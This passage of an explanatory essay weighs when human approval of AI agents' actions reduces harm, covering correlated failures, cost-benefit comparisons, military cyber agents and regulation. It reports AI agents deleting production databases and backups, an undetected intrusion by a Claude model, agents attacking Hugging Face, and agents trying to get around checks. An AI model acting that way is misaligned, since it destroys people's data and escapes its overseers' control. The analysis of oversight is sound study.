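| Lanzhou leak | More than 10,000 people with positive tests | About four months | Most infections, with treatment |

The CrowdStrike update was one of the failures discovered fastest, but it had the widest reach. Fast discovery limits the damage only if the failure is still spreading when people find it.

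### Losses caused by agents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying out the agent (cited in Rabanser et al.). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent reported that the deletion was permanent, but Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier version of the database.

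The nine-second deletion that Wang and colleagues describe was more damaging. It happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database and backups with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

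The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway did not ask for confirmation before a deletion, and the agent's access token covered more than its task required. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one deletion destroyed both. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, but that a full reconstruction would take weeks. It is therefore unclear how much data PocketOS permanently lost.

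Both losses were much smaller than the precedents. The outage that Amazon's Kiro agent caused affected only one service, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on 41 of its servers, about a hundredth as many as Maersk alone had to rebuild.

The damage differed mainly because the agents at Replit and PocketOS could change one customer's systems, whereas CrowdStrike could change software on millions of computers. Speed does not explain the difference, since the PocketOS agent finished in nine seconds.

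Some damage by agents may still be undiscovered. People notice a missing database almost at once, but an intrusion that leaves everything running can go unnoticed for much longer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one intrusion by a Claude model into another organisation's live systems went undetected for months. Companies also have little reason to publicise losses that their customers have not noticed. The known cases therefore show that agents can destroy a small company's data, but they are not enough to estimate the average L reliably.

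### One shared fault in 10,000 deployments

An agent with a narrow reach can still be part of a large loss if many copies fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, about 10 agents fail each month, give or take 3. If the faults all come from one shared component with the same 0.1% monthly chance of failing, all 10,000 agents fail together in one month out of 1,000 on average, and none fail in the other months.

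| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per month | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 316 |
| Chance of more than 30 failures in a month | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures in the worst month out of 1,000 | About 20 | 10,000 |

Companies can learn little about a shared fault from experience. If faults were independent, the companies would see about 120 failures in a year, enough to estimate the rate well. They would have an 89% chance of seeing no failures in ten years if the fault were shared. For example, CrowdStrike's software had worked with several earlier files of the same type because none had used the 21st value.

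A shared fault can also make each failure more expensive. Suppose specialists can restore 50 companies' systems a day, and each day of downtime costs a company $1,000. They would fix ten scattered failures within a day, for a total loss of about $10,000. Ten thousand simultaneous failures would take 200 days to fix, so the average company would wait 100 days and the total loss would be about $1 billion. Because the shared fault causes this in one month out of 1,000, the expected loss is about $1 million a month, a hundred times the loss from independent faults, even though the average number of failures is the same.

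Maersk's network used about 150 servers, called domain controllers, to keep track of who could use which systems. Each could restore the others, but this safeguard worked only if the servers failed independently. NotPetya wiped almost all of them at once. Maersk recovered because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server before the attack reached it, and employees flew its data to Britain.

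AI agents already share many components. They may run on the same model, use the same tools or store their passwords with the same service. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in January 2026, a misconfigured database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens. About 17,000 people controlled those agents, nearly ninety each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that because healthcare, finance and other sectors rely on a few models, one fault can spread to every application that uses the affected model.

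*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, is more reassuring about dependence on a single provider. Providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers can switch to the backup if a model stops working. Having a backup helps less when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody may realise that a switch is necessary, and the backup may make the same mistake.

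### Different models with the same mistakes

Models from different companies agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

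Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test takers would agree more often than random guessers, which makes people a better comparison than random guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

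A formula that Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply to groups of AI agents shows why this matters. If N agents have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

**(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²**

Adding agents shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. The table shows the variance that remains after averaging several forecasts, as a share of a single forecast's variance.

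| Number of forecasts | Independent (ρ = 0) | Typical people (ρ = 0.2) | The three AI models (ρ = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 79% |
| A very large number | 0% | 20% | 77% |

Three people therefore cancel out more of one another's errors than any number of models with a correlation of 0.77 could.

Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar the models' choices were after removing the part that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no clear difference, but seven models form only 21 pairs, so the test could have missed the modest effect Kim and colleagues found.

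In a simulated market, similar behaviour among AI traders was useful while their information was sound. As they replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the official estimate of the true value was too high. When AI models made all the trades, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. A group of agents that normally performs well can therefore fail together when a source they share is wrong. Real markets have more varied participants and information, so the effect may not be the same size there.

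Most agents do work that is different from answering questions or trading. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) examined work closer to theirs by repeating a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program from one specification. Those programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance predicted. The new study used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial test, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs.

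At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Switching to another model would do little to prevent failures caused by an ambiguous instruction, because the instruction would be just as unclear for the new model.

Voting still cut failures by about a factor of three. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

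Developers can choose models that are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models structured their answers to unrelated questions, then picked the groups of five that differed most. When these groups took a majority vote on standard tests, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This is a useful gain for little extra cost, but most of the wrong answers remain.

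Automated reviewers can share an agent's blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends this problem to cases where the same kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it. A flaw that gets past all three stages reaches every customer who installs the software. Shared blind spots therefore both lower the catch rate c and increase L.

More capable models may also reduce losses in ordinary months while leaving the worst month as bad as before. They fail less often, so p falls, but the evidence suggests that they share more of their remaining failures.

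### When the average misleads

The average loss is hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the total. Suppose 999 failures out of 1,000 cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, so the average is about $11,000. A company that has had 100 failures has about a 90% chance of having seen only the $1,000 kind, in which case it would estimate the average at $1,000.

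Real losses come in every size. One common model for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

**P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^a**

The smallest loss is m, and a smaller value of a makes large losses more common. With m at $1,000 and a at 1.1, half of all losses are below about $1,900, but the average is $11,000. Only one failure in 2,000 costs more than $1 million, yet those failures account for half of the average. A company that had recorded 100 failures would have about a 95% chance of never having seen one that large.

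If a is 1 or less, the average has no finite value, because ever larger losses keep adding to it. Actual losses are limited, for example by the number of computers an update can reach, so the average is finite but depends strongly on that limit. Giving agents access to more systems can therefore increase L even if the typical failure does no more damage than before.

The precedents fit this pattern loosely. Dealing with the Morris worm cost individual sites from $200 to more than $53,000. NotPetya cost the eight companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied between $15 million and $670 million each, and two of them, Merck and FedEx, bore almost 60% of the total. But eight companies are too few to establish a distribution, and researchers study disasters like NotPetya because they were unusually large. These cases show how bad a failure can be, but they are poor evidence of how often one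 that bad will happen.

The formula for expected harm still holds for heavy-tailed losses if L is the true average loss, but nobody can measure L well from a few years of ordinary failures. A company that cannot survive the largest loss also needs to know the chance of that loss, because it could go bankrupt even if it can afford the average one.

### Restoring software and recalling organisms

A faulty program can reach millions of computers within minutes, but the people who run those computers can often delete it and restore their data from backups. They can keep any number of identical backups at little cost. Recovery fails when the same fault destroys the backups, as happened at PocketOS. Backups also don't help when an intruder has copied private data, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

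Most laboratory mistakes are also limited, because they only waste material. A wrong recipe at Ginkgo could not infect anyone, since the mixtures contained no living cells. Many microbes bred for laboratory work also survive poorly outside the lab. The exceptions are mistakes involving organisms that can live and reproduce elsewhere. These organisms cannot be patched like software, and recalling Cutter's vaccine did not cure the people it had already infected. The worst biological losses are therefore harder to reverse than most software failures, although far fewer biological mistakes can lead to them.

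Agents in cyber operations are closer to causing a loss on the scale of the precedents. Software companies already deliver updates automatically to millions of computers. An agent's mistake could reach as many if a company let agents write and approve an update and release it to everyone at once. Agents already write many code changes, often with no recorded human reviewer. The remaining barriers are automated tests, staged releases and the people who authorise a release. Pressure to patch within hours could weaken the last two.

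For an agent to cause something like the Cutter incident, a company would have to automate much more than the design of experiments. Agents would need to run large-scale production, judge the safety tests, release the batches and have them shipped. The agents at Ginkgo and AutoDNA did none of this. Regulators would also have to accept an agent's judgement in place of a qualified person's.

An agent that managed supplies at a factory that already grows dangerous bacteria could cause a repeat of the Lanzhou leak. It could record the wrong expiry date for a disinfectant and send the expired disinfectant to the system that treats waste gas. If software accepted the record and nobody tested the gas, the bacteria could escape. The agent would not have to design or handle an organism, so the physical limits that slow the automation of experiments would offer little protection.

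## When keeping a person at a step reduces harm, and when it adds to it

A person who has to approve an agent's actions can stop some of its mistakes, but also delays its correct actions. Keeping a person at a step reduces harm only if the harm from the mistakes they stop outweighs the delay, the labour and the person's own mistakes. The balance can differ from one action to the next, even for the same agent.

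### The comparison

For one action, a human step is worth keeping if

**c × p × L > D + W + M**

The left side is the harm the person prevents. Here p is the failure rate after any automated checks, c is the share of those failures the person catches, and L is the loss from an uncaught failure. On the right, D is the expected loss from the delay, W is the cost of the person's labour, and M is the expected loss from the person's mistakes, such as rejecting a correct action.

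Automated checks lower p, but they also lower c, because people tend to miss the same failures that the checks miss. A company that already uses a check like Anthropic's should set c at about 5%, the share of the check's misses that testers caught.

Three hypothetical cases show how much the effect of human review can vary. In the first, an agent proposes to cut a laptop off a company's network because it seems infected. The agent is wrong 5% of the time, and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work. An analyst who catches 60% of the false alarms saves an average of $6 per proposal, and each review costs about $5 in labour.

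Approval would save slightly more than it costs if the analyst answered at once. But suppose the analyst takes 20 minutes, and a real intruder has a 2% chance of spreading to other machines in that time, at a cost of $50,000. The delay costs $950 on average. If analysts also dismiss 1% of real infections and half of those spread, that adds $238. With both losses included, approval costs about 200 times as much as it saves.

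The 2% may be too low. CrowdStrike's 2025 *Global Threat Report* found that intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to a second, and that the fastest took 51 seconds. Having an analyst examine the laptop after the agent isolates it, instead of before, takes similar labour but gives an intruder no extra time. Requiring approval first would become worthwhile if a false alarm cost about $40,000, as it might for a computer that controls a production line.

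Suppose an agent wants to patch the server that holds a hospital's patient records. The patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $2 million. Staff who first test the patch on a copy of the system catch 80% of such faults, which saves $32,000 on average. The test costs $2,000 in labour and another $2,000 in staff mistakes. Until the hospital installs the patch, intruders have a 0.02% chance per day of doing $10 million of damage, so each day of delay costs $2,000 on average.

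The test is worth keeping if it takes less than 14 days. If criminals are already using the fault elsewhere and the daily chance rises to 0.5%, the limit falls to about 13 hours.

Hospitals have suffered from slow patching and from hasty updates. The WannaCry malware spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England and estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 also disrupted hospitals.

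In the last case, an agent at a laboratory that has worked only with cell-free mixtures proposes its first experiment with living baker's yeast. The plan has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, which would cost $30,000 on average. Most of that is for spoiled material and cleaning, but the average also accounts for a small chance of an accident that closes the laboratory. If two scientists review the plan and together catch 70% of such flaws, they save $2,100 on average.

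| | Isolating a laptop | Patching a hospital server after a one-day test | Starting a new kind of experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the person prevents | $6 | $32,000 | $2,100 |
| Cost of delay | $950 | $2,000 | $600 |
| Cost of labour | $5 | $2,000 | $400 |
| Cost of the person's mistakes | $238 | $2,000 | $250 |
| Keep the human step? | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer for the experiment is the least certain, because the laboratory has no records it can use to estimate p or L. If the average loss were $15,000, the review would cost slightly more than it saved. But the scientists have to review a new kind of experiment only once, so if the laboratory plans 100 runs and the flaw would spoil them all, the same $1,250 review could prevent a much larger loss.

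### The case for removing people

People cause many of the failures that keeping a person at a step is supposed to prevent. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that people played a part in about 60% of data breaches, including cases where criminals tricked employees or stole their passwords. The 2024 edition found that 28% of breaches involved errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, which is closer to the share that reliable automation might avoid.

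The figures for laboratories are higher. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019) attributed 67 to 79% of incidents with a potential exposure in US high-containment laboratories to human error.

These are shares of accidents, so they do not show how often people make mistakes. Suppose people perform 95% of a laboratory's steps and cause 70% of its accidents, while machines perform the other 5% and cause 30%. Each machine step is then about eight times as likely to cause an accident as a human one. Investigators may also blame the last person who touched the equipment when the cause was a confusing procedure.

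Safety engineers have estimated error rates for single tasks, which are more useful here. HEART, a method that Jeremy Williams introduced in 1986, starts from an error rate of 0.04% for a familiar task under the best conditions, 2% for a quick, routine task that needs little skill, and 55% for an unfamiliar task done in a hurry with no real idea of the consequences.

Basic flaws appeared in 0.42% of GPT-5's plates, which is between the two rates for routine work. The comparison is rough, because designing a plate takes many decisions and software had already rejected some bad designs. Still, an agent with software checks may not need to improve much to match people at routine work.

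In network defence, delay is a stronger argument than human error against keeping a person at a step. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, cites an investigation by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that attackers using AI took less than ten hours to carry out an intrusion that would have taken people an estimated two weeks. A team that reviews its alerts every morning has about ten working days to interrupt a two-week attack, but could miss a ten-hour one.

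Some defensive actions must happen too quickly for a person to review them. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. That delay would not be justified however many errors a reviewer caught. But grids have long used automatic switches that disconnect faulty equipment by fixed rules, so removing the person does not always require an agent.

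Large numbers of agents also strain human reviewers, whose attention is limited. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands and reports that experts do not always recommend human approval. If reviewers did not have to approve the laptop decision, they would have more time for the hospital patch.

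### Unfamiliar and shared mistakes

People who want to keep human steps can reply that people's mistakes are better understood than agents'. Laboratories know that tired technicians skip steps and misread labels, so they use checklists and coloured caps. An agent may fail in ways no technician would, as when agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Precautions designed for human mistakes may not prevent such failures.

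A good record can reduce this uncertainty, but it has to be long. If an agent has completed n independent actions without a failure, there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about

**3 ÷ n**

The lower of HEART's two human error rates for routine work is 0.04%. To show that an agent fails less often than that, a company would need about 7,500 successful actions in a row, and somebody would have to check each one well enough to notice a silent failure. When the developer replaces the model, much of that evidence may no longer apply.

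Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake, so if they misunderstand a patch, they could break hundreds of hospitals' systems in one night. Each hospital weighs only its own losses, so it could reasonably remove its human step even though the combined effect of many hospitals doing so would be dangerous.

This is an argument for a check that does not share the agent's faults, but the check need not be a person. If the supplier sends the patch to a few hospitals first, the others can learn from what happens there. A staged release takes longer, but it protects against mistakes that neither the agent nor a human reviewer would recognise in advance.

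### Whether adoption waits for proof of reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are fairly optimistic that organisations will make these choices sensibly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, even if models improve quickly. Companies have to reorganise their work before they can benefit from a new technology, and where mistakes are dangerous, safety concerns and regulation slow them further.

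They also think companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since an unreliable system loses them money and customers. They therefore expect people to give an AI system more power only after it has worked reliably on less consequential tasks. They also expect people's work to increasingly involve controlling AI, through direct supervision and tools such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs.

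Some uses of agents in 2026 fit this view. British civil servants had agents search government code but checked the findings themselves. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The published laboratory projects gave agents harmless tasks and kept people available.

In other cases, people adopted agents without waiting for proof that they were reliable. Many Claude Code users switch off permission checks, and there is no sign that anyone at PocketOS had judged the agent reliable enough to be allowed to delete backups. A badly chosen permission turned an ordinary coding job into a risky use, and a company cannot wait for proof of reliability if it does not know the use is risky.

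Governments are also pushing for speed. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 includes a pledge to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues that agents are changing cyber operations faster than people are developing the means to deploy them responsibly. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, however, so military haste is outside the scope of their argument and does not refute it.

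One could argue that companies have always learned from accidents with new technology. Anthropic, for example, replaced most manual approvals after finding that people approved dangerous commands. But this argument is convincing only if the early accidents stay small enough to learn from.

### The US Army's agents

The US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries, is introducing AI agents to its own networks in stages, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents first work in a sandbox, where people correct and retrain them, and later move to the live network. The command plans to loosen the limits on them gradually.

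Each agent must qualify for a defined job, much as a soldier would. In August 2026 the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", quoted in TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October, Eubank described all of the agents' work as "human-in-the-loop".

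That label may overstate how closely people supervised the agents. The teams of agents checked in with people daily, and Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, if people review the work only at the daily check-in, each review covers about three months' worth of human work, which is closer to an audit than to approving each action. Eubank also said that none of the agents had strayed, but this is weak evidence of a low failure rate unless we know how many actions they took and how closely anyone checked.

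The Army wants a complete, automatic record of every action its defensive agents take, according to DefenseScoop. Such a record would help people find repeated faults, but it would not prevent the first one.

The command has looser requirements for ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned system of agents that would move through networks and neutralise targets. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, quotes a requirement from a public project page that the system "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on networks with no outside connection. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes documents showing that the system is mainly for attack and that neutralising a target could include disabling or deleting it.

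The project was still at an early stage on October 8, when its organisers chose a bid, with a contract to follow. In their slides, they had planned a prototype for around November 23, about six months after the start of work, so the schedule had probably slipped.

When an agent is inside a disconnected network, people outside may have no way to approve its actions or tell it to stop. They would have to make the important decisions before launch, like a pilot firing a missile that finds its own target. In one example from the slides, the software copies itself to other devices on the same network. In 1988, Robert Morris misjudged how fast his worm would copy itself, even though it followed fixed rules.

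David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous", partly because AI systems have already attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the attack on Hugging Face supports his point about unintended targets.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

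### Guidance for other organisations

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises Australian organisations on cybersecurity, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with international partners in May 2026. The agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They also advise organisations to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. ASD recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks.

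Requiring a person to approve deletions might have saved PocketOS's data, if the reviewer had noticed that the command would also destroy the backups. Deletions can usually wait, so the delay would have done little harm.

The same principle is harder to apply to emergencies. In July 2026, ASD recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" by agents that defend networks. Shutting down a payment system is high-impact, but leaving it running while waiting for approval could let an intruder empty accounts. An organisation could decide in advance which emergency measures an agent may take alone, and limit those to measures that staff can reverse.

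In August, after an agent acted against people's wishes, ASD advised individuals to have a person review and approve agents' actions and to avoid giving agents broad access. Limiting access may protect them more than review does, because reviewers miss many bad actions, while an agent without access to backups cannot easily delete them.

### A laboratory agent with set authority

A person can also approve limits on what an agent does instead of approving each action. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto, with an agent running on Claude Opus 5. The agent decided which samples to measure, in what order, and which to measure again.

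Before starting, the agent drafted limits on the goal, the method, the number of measurements and the samples it could use. A researcher approved these limits once and switched on the agent's authority to act. The agent could not control the instrument directly, so it sent requests to other software, which checked them against the limits and the state of the instrument. If the software refused a request, it returned the reason, and the agent could change the request or ask the researcher.

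The researchers tried this on 28 samples from a search for a good way to make a known dye. The agent's ranking of the oxidants, the chemicals that drive the reaction, matched a conventional analysis, and three chemists confirmed its identification of the dye. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. If a person had needed to approve every measurement, the instrument would have stood idle for much of that time.

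The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Only one of the 12 was about authority. The agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its authority, and when the software refused, the agent posted the request for the researcher to consider. The others were mostly duplicate requests or conflicts over a busy instrument. This is good evidence that the checks work in ordinary use, but unlike the agents at OpenAI, this agent showed no sign of trying to get around them.

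The approval step failed in a different way, because the system could not amend approved limits. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The new number went into the campaign's record without formal approval. This change was harmless, but someone could have removed an important limit the same way.

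The limits also affected how the agent worked. Liu and colleagues replayed the experiment with stored data and varied the maximum number of measurements. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement. In a single trial with enough measurements for every sample, it measured them in order and reached the best one at its 21st measurement.

The researchers did not test the emergency stop during the real experiment. The checks also cover only whether a request is within the limits, so the person who approves the limits still has to judge whether the chemistry is dangerous. People designed the experiment with the agent's help and prepared all the samples, and a mistaken measurement could do little damage. An agent that also mixed chemicals would need stricter limits.

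### Biosafety review and DNA orders

Biologists have long used a similar arrangement for experiments done by people. US institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for work with engineered DNA must have a biosafety committee. For many kinds of experiment, the committee must approve the plan before work begins. It reviews the organism, procedures and precautions, but does not approve each run. This puts people at the decision where they seemed most useful in the yeast example.

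An agent could weaken this arrangement by gradually changing an experiment until it no longer matches the approved plan. A laboratory can prevent this by enforcing the committee's conditions in software and requiring a new review for any change they don't allow.

The US requirement is a condition of federal funding, so a private company that receives none may be free to ignore it unless local law requires compliance. Britain's regulations on genetically modified organisms cover private laboratories too, and require a risk assessment before work starts.

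Many companies that make DNA to order provide another check. Their software compares each order with sequences of concern, an expert examines the orders it flags, and the company verifies the customer. This screening happens outside the laboratory, so an agent's mistake about what it is ordering does not disable it. A laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA did, needs an equivalent check of its own.

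Industry screening in the United States has been mainly voluntary. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

### Europe's rules and Carnegie's proposals

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and, where appropriate, stop them. It also mentions automation bias. But the Act has no separate category for agents and excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, as Csernatoni and Pawlak point out in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation.

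The Act also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, which probably covers some laboratory agents. Its list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that isolates laptops may therefore face no oversight requirement. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

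Csernatoni and Pawlak think Europe relies too much on checking products before they reach the market, because an agent's behaviour changes with its tools and surroundings. They propose monitoring agents while they run, limiting what they may do, logging their actions, reporting serious failures and giving people a way to suspend an agent. They would also put more responsibility on the organisations that use agents.

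The PocketOS deletion supports that emphasis, since no test of the model alone would have found the weaknesses in the company's setup. But the deletion was too fast for monitoring to have helped much, so limits on access matter most for fast and irreversible actions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability could give companies a reason to keep a person at useful steps even where no rule requires it. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

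A traditional test for negligence in US courts resembles the inequality. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. If the burden was smaller, leaving out the precaution was negligent. California's case may be decided on other legal questions, but foreseeability and the burden of precautions are likely to matter in any case of this kind.

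OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the June 2026 alert about the agents' message board, which seems to help California. Stopping a test usually disrupts little, because no customer depends on it, so D was probably small. But OpenAI could argue that agents posting messages to one another did not make an attack on another company foreseeable.

The suit concerns a developer that was running its own agents, so it may not settle who pays when a customer's agent does the damage. At PocketOS, the model, the coding tool, the cloud service and the access token came from or through different parties, and each could blame another. A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

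### Binding rules, voluntary rules and gaps

Most risk management by AI developers is voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents. Such laws apply to developers and seldom determine which steps an agent's user must leave to a person.

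| Step | Main rule or guidance | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an Army agent work unsupervised on the Army's network | Governance board in Army Cyber Command | Yes, but the Army can change its own rules |
| Launching an autonomous cyber attack | Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons | Not for cyber capabilities |
| Deleting a company's critical records | ASD and its partners' guidance | No |
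| Using a high-risk AI system in the EU | Human oversight under the AI Act | From December 2027 at the earliest, with exceptions |
| Starting work with engineered organisms | Biosafety review | Yes in Britain, and with federal funding in the US |
| Making DNA to order in the US | Industry screening | Mostly voluntary |
| Choosing the next measurement within approved limits | The laboratory's own rules | Only inside the laboratory |

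General laws on negligence, data protection and computer crime still apply to all of these steps, but they usually let the organisation decide where people should check the work. Outside regulated fields such as aviation and medical devices, no US rule specifically requires a person to approve a software update before a company sends it to millions of computers.
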